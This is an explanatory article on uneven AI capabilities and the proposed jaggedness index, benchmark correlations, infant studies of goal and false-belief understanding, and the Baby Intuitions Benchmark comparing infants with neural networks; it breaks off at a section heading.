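# Uneven AI abilities and trust in AI social judgment

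## What does it mean to call an AI's abilities uneven?

AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, perform some tasks as well as a human expert but do badly at others that most people would find easier. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. A system is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from people's, so someone used to judging people's abilities will often guess wrongly what else it can do.

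*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example from November 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, and to make it fun. The model built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, annotated the poems with Auden's published comments, and used other AI agents to criticise the prose and check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the job would have taken people months. But the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but noticed none of them unprompted, even though noticing that a web page is dull seems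 easier than recreating the course.

One user's experience is weak evidence, and Mollick is unsure whether the model or the vague request was at fault. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Both accounts are impressions rather than measurements, but both writers see a weakness in knowing what another person wants or how that person will react.

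### Profiles, judgments and reliance

A *capability profile* lists a system's scores task by task instead of combining them into one overall score. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on ten areas of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. That year's models did well on tasks that required knowledge and very badly at storing anything in long-term memory. Most scores in these profiles come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with agreed answers.

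A *social judgment* is a conclusion about what people intend, believe, feel or deserve, or about how to act towards them. *Theory of mind* is a narrower term for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them without telling her, predicting that she will look in the drawer takes theory of mind. Deciding whether her brother owes her an apology is a social judgment, which requires theory of mind and many other abilities. An AI could therefore score well on the first kind of question and still answer the second kind badly.

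*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is acting on its output. A person can have one without the other. Suppose a clinic uses a model to pick out messages from patients in distress. The clinic is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use and is responsible for how it is used. A receptionist there may distrust the model and still rely on it because nobody has time to read every message, while a doctor may think highly of it and never look at the messages it flags. *Calibrated reliance* means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the case at hand warrants. If the model detects nearly all the distress in adults' messages but only half of it in teenagers', a well-calibrated clinic lets it sort the adults' messages and has a person read the teenagers'.

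Unevenness makes that kind of calibration difficult. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that people who see a model at its best will overestimate its floor, the level below which its performance does not drop. The same inference is often sound enough when applied to people, since a colleague who can annotate Auden will usually notice when a page is boring.

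### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation that AI abilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while perception, which people do without conscious effort, took a great deal. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still describes robots fairly well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their success rate on real household tasks at 12%.

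Language models were uneven within what had counted as reasoning, and a division between thinking and perceiving does not account for this unevenness. Morris and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

The present vocabulary dates from September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and seven co-authors published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on knowledge workers using AI. The frontier is the border between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides. In *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces what came next. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed "jagged intelligence"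 for models that solve complex mathematical problems but also fail at "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from there.

Changing the noun from "frontier" to "intelligence" altered the meaning a little, because a frontier moves as models improve, while "jagged intelligence" sounds like a lasting trait of the machine. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last but say it may be limited to the present stage of development.

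Individual examples of uneven ability go out of date. Early in 2026, the favourite example was reading a clock. VentureBeat (2026) quoted Stanford researchers on models that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the best model of the Gemini 3 Pro generation read 39.4% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with 90.7% for people. Several generations of models have appeared since. By November, Mollick wrote that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe. A list of failures is therefore a poor definition of unevenness, and a measure would be more useful.

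### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose one. For each task in a capability profile they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which expresses how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of +1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person on that task, and a z of −1 puts it the same distance below. They then clip z at a limit C, for which they suggest 3, so that a single vastly superhuman score cannot swamp the others. The full set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those scores over the N tasks:

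J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the mean of the z-scores. J ranges from 0 to C, where 0 means the model differs from people by the same amount on every task. J does not measure quality, since a model that is equally bad at every task also gets 0.

The worked example uses the AIME, an American mathematics contest with fifteen questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
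|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the formula reduces to half the distance between the two z-scores. This gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored −1.02 and 1.99, and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.47 and 2.29. The newer model improved on both tests, but far more on the one where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been weak, so its profile is more even.

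Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and little more can be concluded from them because the two rows for each model compare it with different kinds of people. AIME entrants are high-school students who have already done well in an earlier round, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from ordinary adults. Most adults would solve few AIME problems or none, so compared with them both models would probably score the maximum of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3 without any change in the models.

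The tests' maximum scores also distort the result. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, giving it an index of 0.47 even though it showed no weakness on either test.

The zero point is also a problem. Morris and colleagues compare models with groups because, as they acknowledge, individual people are uneven too. But averaging across a group cancels out its members' unevenness. If people's scores on two tasks correlate at 0.5, a typical person's index on those tasks is about 0.5. We can't tell whether 0.91 is high without knowing how far ordinary people's indices are from zero on the same tests, and the example doesn't include that figure.

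The score x also depends on more than the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored poorly on the two-dimensional puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this apparent jaggedness to the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and returns its moves. The score tripled once the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Five weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the next model reached 62.7% under the benchmark's standard harness, which lets a model carry its own notes forward. Morris and colleagues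 accordingly separate the jaggedness of a model from that of the whole system a deployer works with, including its tools and interface.

### Scores that rise together

AI models that do well on one benchmark have a strong tendency to do well on others. Popular accounts of jaggedness often claim more than that abilities are uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills in humans, but not in AI. This is wrong as a description of how models differ from one another.

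In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on all sorts of mental tests correlate positively. A single statistical dimension, the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In language models the share is usually larger. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, the mean correlation was 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it adds little independent support because its data come from the same leaderboard operator. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own collection, finds a median rank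 correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because the models were released at different times. If children aged five to fifteen take a spelling test and a long-jump test, their results will correlate because older children do better at both. Collections of models likewise mix old, weak systems with new, strong ones. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, and that adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to just under 60%. This general factor remained dominant after the adjustment. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's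 score on an unseen benchmark somewhat better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted the data best.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in benchmark scores, separate from the general factor. It combines strength at long computer tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The piece also gives two possible explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but social judgment should improve along with mathematics and coding under the first explanation, while under the second it improves only if somebody works on it.

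The large correlation studies cannot settle that because they don't test theory of mind. Their batteries cover academic knowledge, coding, instruction following, professional tasks and similar skills. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) included a theory of mind test in *AwarenessBench*, which covered 18 models, none newer than GPT-5, in four areas, including social awareness. Scores varied more from model to model within each area (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than they did overall (6.5). Those figures imply an average correlation between the areas of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which is weaker than in Zhu's data.

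Models that are better at one task are sometimes worse at another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely sound harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. To do well at both, a model has to work out what the person wants rather than rely on a general tendency to refuse or comply.

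Strong correlation and jaggedness can still occur together because they describe different things. Suppose three models attempt two tasks, and people average 50 on each task with a standard deviation of 20.

| Model | Task A | Task B | Gap | z on A | z on B | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Second | 70 | 30 | 40 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

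Scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated across the three models. The correlation depends only on how far each score is from the three-model average for its task, and those distances are −10, 0 and +10 on both tasks. The averages, 70 on task A and 30 on task B, don't affect the correlation, but the jaggedness is entirely in the difference between them. Each model is above the human average on task A and below it on task B. From the first model to the third, the shortfall on task B shrinks from 30 points to 10, but the lead on task A grows by the same amount, so the gap between the two tasks stays at 40 points.

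A general score can therefore help someone choose between these models, since the best at A is also the best at B, but the third model's 80 on task A doesn't help someone decide whether to give it task B. Epoch AI's staff faced this problem in practice in autumn 2026, when they gave models parts of their regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee.

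## What do infants understand about other people's intentions?

When we call an AI's abilities uneven, we are comparing them with people's, and some of people's social abilities appear very early. One is *intention-reading*, which means working out the goal of an action by watching it, without being told the goal. Babies can do this for simple goals months before they can talk. Psychologists have also reported that babies prefer kind characters to unkind ones and keep track of other people's mistaken beliefs, but large replications have left both claims in doubt.

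### How looking time becomes evidence

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure where they look and for how long. The *violation-of-expectation method* relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that break their expectations than at events that confirm them, so researchers treat longer looking at one outcome as a sign of surprise. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) describes this tendency in its review of two decades of such experiments.

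Researchers first build an expectation by showing a baby, seated on a parent's lap, the same kind of event several times. They repeat it either a fixed number of times or until the baby loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, gives a rule for deciding when this has happened. An observer times each look until the baby has looked away for two seconds in a row or 30 seconds have passed. The baby has habituated when the total looking time for three consecutive events falls below half the total for the first three. For example, a baby whose first three looks last 10, 9 and 8 seconds has habituated once three consecutive later looks total less than 13.5 seconds.

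The researchers then show babies an event that fits the supposed expectation and another that breaks it. Each baby sees both events, or separate groups see one each, and the researchers compare the average looking times.

A reliable difference in looking time shows that infants can tell the two events apart, but not why they look longer at one of them. That event may be surprising, or it may just be newer or livelier. Good experiments separate these explanations by designing the test so that novelty alone would produce the opposite result, or by showing the same test to babies who saw a different first stage. Equal looking is harder to interpret. The babies may have had no expectation, they may have missed the change, or the experiment may have included too few of them to detect a small effect. The results are also group averages, so they are weak evidence about any one baby.

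### Goals and efficient action

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this method to test whether infants see a reach as aimed at an object or only as a movement towards a place. Babies watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then changed places. In the tests that followed, the actor sometimes reached right for the bear, along a new path, and sometimes reached left, now for the ball. Nine-month-olds looked longer when she took the ball, even though her arm moved as it had before. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

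Baillargeon and colleagues describe a variation which suggests that the babies had not just learned to associate the hand with the bear. When the bear is the only toy present in the first stage, babies see just as many reaches for it, but in the test they look equally at both events. They seem to need to see the actor choose the bear over something else before they expect her to choose it again. Other laboratories have repeated the original result many times, and Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions in which the actor picks the object up or moves towards it with the whole body.

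*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants expect agents to move efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched an agent go round or over an obstacle to reach a target. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the agent either going straight to the target or making the same detour as before. The babies looked longer at the detour even though they had already seen it many times, so a preference for novelty can't explain the result. Another group first saw the agent make the detour while the obstacle was out of the way, behind the agent. Those babies looked about equally at the two test events, presumably because the detour had never made sense. Baillargeon and colleagues report that many laboratories have replicated these findings too, with infants as young as six months.

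The agent does not have to look like a person. In one experiment in their review, six-month-olds expected a box to take the short way if it had earlier gone round the obstacle on different sides, but not if it had always used the same side. In another, five-month-olds stopped treating a moving box as having a preference when a long handle stuck out of it through the wall, which left it unclear whether the box was moving by itself. Infants appear to look for signs that a thing controls its own actions.

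Expectations about efficiency are harder to find when researchers record where children look before an action. In the eye-tracking study *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints*, participants watched an agent repeatedly take one of two paths until that path was blocked. Adults then looked ahead to the open path, while two-year-olds and five-year-olds kept looking towards the blocked one. The researchers think the children's gaze followed the agent's past behaviour. Five-year-olds presumably know that a blocked path is useless, so this measure probably misses things that children understand.

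Toddlers can also show what they understand by acting. In Meltzoff (1995), *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, forty 18-month-olds each received five toys built in the laboratory so that none of the children could have seen them before. One group watched an adult perform an act with each toy, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another group watched the adult try three times and fail, as when his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell or his stick missed the button on a box. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

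| What the toddlers saw first | Performed the intended act, all five toys | Dumbbell only |
|---|---|---|
| Adult succeeds | 76% | 100% |
| Adult tries and fails | 80% | 80% |
| Adult handles the toy without trying | 20% | 40% |
| No demonstration | 24% | 20% |

The toddlers who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act completed. After the adult aimed the stick at the box's button and missed, nine toddlers in ten pressed the button with the stick. In the handling group, where the adult slid the stick right beside the button, only one in ten did, so the toddlers were responding to more than what the adult had touched. Nine of the ten children in the handling group copied at least one of the adult's pointless actions, so toddlers could copy movements, but they pursued the adult's goal instead when they could see one.

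Meltzoff then had a machine with pincers make the same slipping movements on the dumbbell. In a group of sixty new toddlers, 60% of those who saw a person make the movements then pulled the dumbbell apart themselves. Only 10% of those who saw the machine did so, which was no higher than the rate with no demonstration. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals. The box experiments suggest a narrower conclusion, since babies do attribute goals to objects that seem to make choices, and this machine did not seem to make any.

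### Helpers and hinderers

A baby who sees that someone wants to climb a hill is reading an intention. Thinking better of a person who helps the climber is closer to a social judgment, and there is much weaker evidence that babies do this.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), babies of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try twice to climb a steep hill and fall back. On its third attempt, a helper pushed it to the top or a hinderer pushed it down. An experimenter then held out both characters, and 26 of the 28 babies reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to the hinderer. When the climber was a plain block without eyes that never moved by itself, the babies had no preference between the character that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom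 called social evaluation a biological adaptation.

Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and babies may just like whatever goes with bouncing. In their videos, ten-month-olds reached for the hinderer if the climber bounced after being pushed down. Hamlin replied that the climber in those videos had loose eyes that often pointed downhill, so babies couldn't tell that it wanted to go up. When she tested both sets of videos, 20 of 24 babies chose the helper in hers and 9 of 24 in theirs. Because the sets also differed in other ways, such as the climber's speed, she ran a further experiment that separated gaze from bouncing, and concluded that gaze was what mattered.

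Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the preference. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat a related experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box. Neither attempt found a preference. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used hill animations from Hamlin's laboratory and began testing only after Hamlin had approved the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Hamlin's laboratory used the same animations. They also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies that found an overall preference for helpers, but warned of unpublished failures and noted that Hamlin and her collaborators tended to get larger effects than independent teams.

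The ManyBabies4 project, whose team included Hamlin, then repeated the video version of the hill study on a much larger scale. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw an inanimate object pushed up and down, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

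Excluding 44% of the babies is a weakness, though a common one in experiments that need a baby to sit still and then reach. But judging from the percentages, at least 300 of the included infants saw the helping and hindering, so the margin of error is less than six percentage points. A true rate much above 55% is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, at least for these videos and this age, and the 2007 rate of 93% is far outside the range.

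In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants videos over Zoom in which one rabbit puppet returned a bear's dropped ball and another ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together, the infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.06 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.58 seconds. Twenty-two of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

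This experiment differs from ManyBabies 4 in the babies' age, the story and the measure, and any of these could explain why the results disagree. But it is small, and it comes from the research group whose effects have tended to be larger. Its measure is also ambiguous, because it treats longer looking as liking, while the violation-of-expectation method treats it as surprise. A baby who stares at the rabbit that gave the ball back may like it or may just find it more interesting.

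The preference also disappeared easily. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one of the rabbits acted out of character once, after four consistent acts. Average looking times still favoured the more helpful rabbit, but only 27 of the 48 infants looked longer at it, which is close to chance. When the inconsistent act came first, 35 of 69 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and none of the analyses showed a preference. Real people are rarely helpful every time, so even on a generous reading, an 11-month-old's evaluations would be of limited use in everyday life.

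### False beliefs

A *false-belief task* tests whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do. In the standard version, a child watches one doll hide a toy and leave, then a second doll move the toy. When asked where the first doll will look, four-year-olds typically name the original location, while most three-year-olds name the toy's actual location. Because of these results, many psychologists thought for years that children begin to understand beliefs at about four.

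Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, measured how long infants looked instead of asking them a question. Fifty-six infants watched an actor hide a toy watermelon slice in a green box. The toy or one of the boxes then moved, sometimes in the actor's sight and sometimes not, and the actor reached into one of the boxes.

| What happened before the test | Toy is in | Actor thinks it is in | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
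|---|---|---|---|
| Actor sees the yellow box move and return | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Actor sees the toy move to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Toy moves to yellow, unseen by the actor | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| Actor sees the toy move to yellow, but not its return | Green | Yellow | Green |

In every row, the infants looked longer when the actor searched somewhere other than where she thought the toy was. Together, the results rule out several simpler strategies. The pattern would have been reversed in the last two rows if the infants had expected her to go to the toy's real location, and in the second and fourth rows if they had expected her to repeat her earlier reach into the green box.

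The rule that people look for things where they last saw them fits all four rows without involving belief. Onishi and Baillargeon acknowledged this and gave two reasons for preferring their own interpretation. They assumed that children are born with a system for reasoning about mental states, and they had further results, then presented only at conferences, in which infants predicted a search even though the actor had to infer where the toy was. The assumption is the point in dispute, so their case depends mostly on the further results. The psychologists Perner and Ruffman objected that an understanding of belief should show up in a variety of situations, as it does at age four. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded by testing 18-month-olds on false beliefs about what an object is, rather than where it is, and again reported success.

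Other researchers used an eye-tracker to see where toddlers look before an actor moves, when there is no strange outcome to attract their gaze. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, reported that 25-month-olds correctly anticipated what an actor with a false belief would do. Two of those three later joined Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, and tested 160 toddlers with the original materials. Only about half looked in advance to where the agent was going to act. Toddlers who don't anticipate an action can't show whether they take beliefs into account, so the failed replication is evidence against the test more than against toddlers' understanding of beliefs.

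The ManyBabies 2 collaboration therefore tried an easier test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent who knew something with one who was merely ignorant of it. In pilot studies, both toddlers and adults looked ahead to the goal of an action, so the basic measure worked. In the main study, the 703 adults' looking patterns differed depending on whether the agent knew. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference.

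This result is harder to explain away than the 2021 one, because toddlers in the pilots could anticipate a simple action. Schuwerk and colleagues, who include Baillargeon, leave open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or failed to show it. Looking ahead is itself a skill that develops, and the nine-month-olds in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* did not systematically anticipate even where an object would appear. ManyBabies 2 also didn't test false beliefs or surprise, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2005 experiment. But if infants understand false beliefs at 15 months, they should be able to tell knowledge from ignorance by age two, and the largest study so far did not find that they could.

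### Rival explanations

Even the well-replicated findings don't settle what a baby has in mind. In 1995, György Gergely and Gergely Csibra credited 12-month-olds with attributing intentions. Three years later, in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they argued instead for a "teleological" stance with no mental states in it. The question of why the chicken crossed the road can be answered with "To get to the other side" or "It wanted to be on the other side". The first answer mentions only an action and its outcome. A baby who assumes that actions lead efficiently to outcomes, given the obstacles in the way, can pass both Woodward's test and the detour test. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) still describes this as a sophisticated way of representing action. It relies on abstract concepts, which would explain why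 infants apply it to boxes as well as hands.

Baillargeon and colleagues think babies are born with a basic framework for explaining agents' actions by what the agents want, know and believe. The two accounts make different predictions only when the agent is mistaken or sees something the baby doesn't. In one experiment that Baillargeon and colleagues cite, an agent faced two identical toys, one under a clear cover and one under an opaque cover. Sixteen-month-olds could see neither toy, but they expected her to reach for the one she could see. False beliefs would be a more decisive test, which is why the failed replications matter so much to this dispute.

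A third group of researchers holds that babies learn about other people's actions by acting themselves. Meltzoff (2005) links imitation to seeing others as "like me", and that in turn to understanding their minds. The timing of infants' development fits this view, since three-month-olds, who can't yet reach and grasp unaided, look equally at both events in Woodward's test, while five-month-olds do not. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, by Woo (2023), describes a similar parallel with two-step actions. Younger infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket fail to use it to bring a toy closer, and they also fail to see that someone opening a box wants the toy inside.

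But abilities that both improve with age will appear together whether or not one causes the other. Babies also attribute goals to boxes, whose movements are nothing like their own. Woo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can infer the goals of reaches before they have any experience of reaching. Practice may still help babies learn which goals people usually have.

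Perceptual explanations, such as infants' liking for bouncing, have cast the most doubt on results that depend on one set of videos. They are less convincing for findings about goals, because researchers have found the same pattern with hands, robots and animated shapes, and have found that it disappears when the agent has no choice or no control. Woodward reviewed this work and concluded that repeated contact between a hand and a toy does not readily explain the pattern.

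Experiments have firmly established that infants in their first year expect people to keep pursuing the same object and to take an efficient route to it. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark later adapted experiments of this kind for machines. It is unsettled whether babies also prefer helpers or understand that someone can be wrong.

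## Can machines read the intentions that infants read?

Since 2021, researchers have tested machines on animated versions of the infant experiments about goals and efficient action. Neural networks trained on similar animations learned to predict efficient routes, but not which object an agent was trying to reach. Programs with a built-in account of how agents plan passed almost every test, but they did not have to interpret the video themselves. General-purpose AI models have improved quickly, and the best now match adults on a simple animated test. They are still far behind people at reading social situations in ordinary pictures and videos.

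### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues introduced the Baby Intuitions Benchmark in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* in 2021. It is a set of short silent animations that both infants and machines can watch. They show a grid from above, with walls and a few simple shapes. One shape, the agent, moves around but has no eyes or limbs, so its movements are almost the only clue to what it is doing. Each episode follows the violation-of-expectation method. Eight familiarisation trials show how the agent behaves, and then a test video ends in either an expected or an unexpected outcome.

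The goal-directed task adapts Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball. In all eight familiarisation trials, the agent starts from the same place and moves to the same one of two objects, for example a blue one on the left rather than a red one on the right. The objects then swap places. In the expected outcome, the agent goes right, to the blue object. In the unexpected outcome, it goes left, to the red one. The unexpected video looks more like the earlier trials, so an observer who has learned only where the agent goes will be surprised by the expected one instead.

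In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom while the parents kept their eyes closed. The first experiment covered two of the six tasks, with 26 infants, who looked longer at the unexpected outcome in both (p = .040 for the goal-directed task and p = .016 for the efficient-agent task). The second experiment covered all six tasks, with 58 infants and 288 sessions.

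The researchers also gave the videos to three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers had first trained the networks on episodes from the benchmark's set of 28,000 background episodes, which show elements of the tests in simpler combinations. In some, the agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects next to it. To pass the goal-directed task, a network has to combine what it learned from both. The researchers measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error in any frame.

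The table gives the results of the second experiment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no tendency either way. Researchers usually call a difference reliable when its p-value is below .05.

| Task | Outcome that should be more surprising | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to the other object after the objects swap places | Looked longer (p = .049) | None passed |
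| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, rather than a new one, goes to the other object | No reliable difference (p = .071) | No difference |
| Inaccessible-goal | The agent goes to the other object although its usual one is not walled off | No reliable difference (p = .891) | Only the video network was more surprised |
| Efficient-agent | An agent that used to go round obstacles makes the same detour when they are gone | Looked longer (p = .008) | More surprised, and more strongly than infants |
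| Inefficient-agent | An agent that always made needless detours makes another | No reliable difference (p = .119) | Not more surprised |
| Instrumental-action | The agent fetches a key that it no longer needs | No reliable difference (p = .853) | More surprised, but only when the barrier was absent |

The claim that "infants outperform AI" fits only the goal-directed task well. On the full benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, the networks scored 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6% on this task. The network with the lowest score had learned the location instead of the object. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The infants' result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and would not reach it after a correction for running six tests. But the first experiment found the same effect, as have many laboratories using Woodward's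 method, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Infants and networks both passed the efficient-agent task. The infants showed no reliable difference on the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental-action tasks, so these tasks can't show that the networks fell short of infants. The networks' partial successes don't show much understanding either. Stojnić and colleagues point out that the video network could have passed the inaccessible-goal task by learning that agents go to objects and that walls block them, without learning what any agent prefers.

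The infants' null results don't prove that they lack these abilities either. In the multi-agent task, the infants looked slightly longer at the expected outcome, possibly because it was the only video with a new agent in it. In the instrumental-action task, the agent opened a barrier by putting a triangular key into a lock, and the infants had no experience with such a tool. Earlier studies found that infants understood tools, but those studies used familiar tools or let the infants try them first.

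How the networks are judged on the inefficient-agent task depends on what researchers count as the right answer. Gandhi and colleagues believed that infants expect nothing in particular from an agent that has always moved inefficiently, and they criticised the networks for expecting efficiency from it. In the 2023 experiment, infants' looking times for this agent did not differ reliably between the two outcomes, but the pattern did not differ reliably from the one for the efficient agent either (p = .484). Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants expect efficiency by default and criticised the networks for not doing so, but the data are compatible with both views.

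The paper's overall measure of similarity also needs careful interpretation. It is the typical distance between a network's standardised surprise and the infants' standardised looking times across the six tasks, so lower scores mean greater similarity. The three networks scored 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492, while an imaginary observer with no expectations scored 0.143. The networks were therefore poor models of infants, but this observer did well mainly because the infants' average responses were small.

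Later networks did somewhat better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer matched infants more closely but tended to exploit peculiarities of its training data. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* describes another transformer that improved on earlier results but did poorly on eight new tasks with several interacting agents. All of these were small, specialised networks, so their failures are weak evidence of what the large general-purpose models of 2026 can do.

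### Working backwards from an action to a goal

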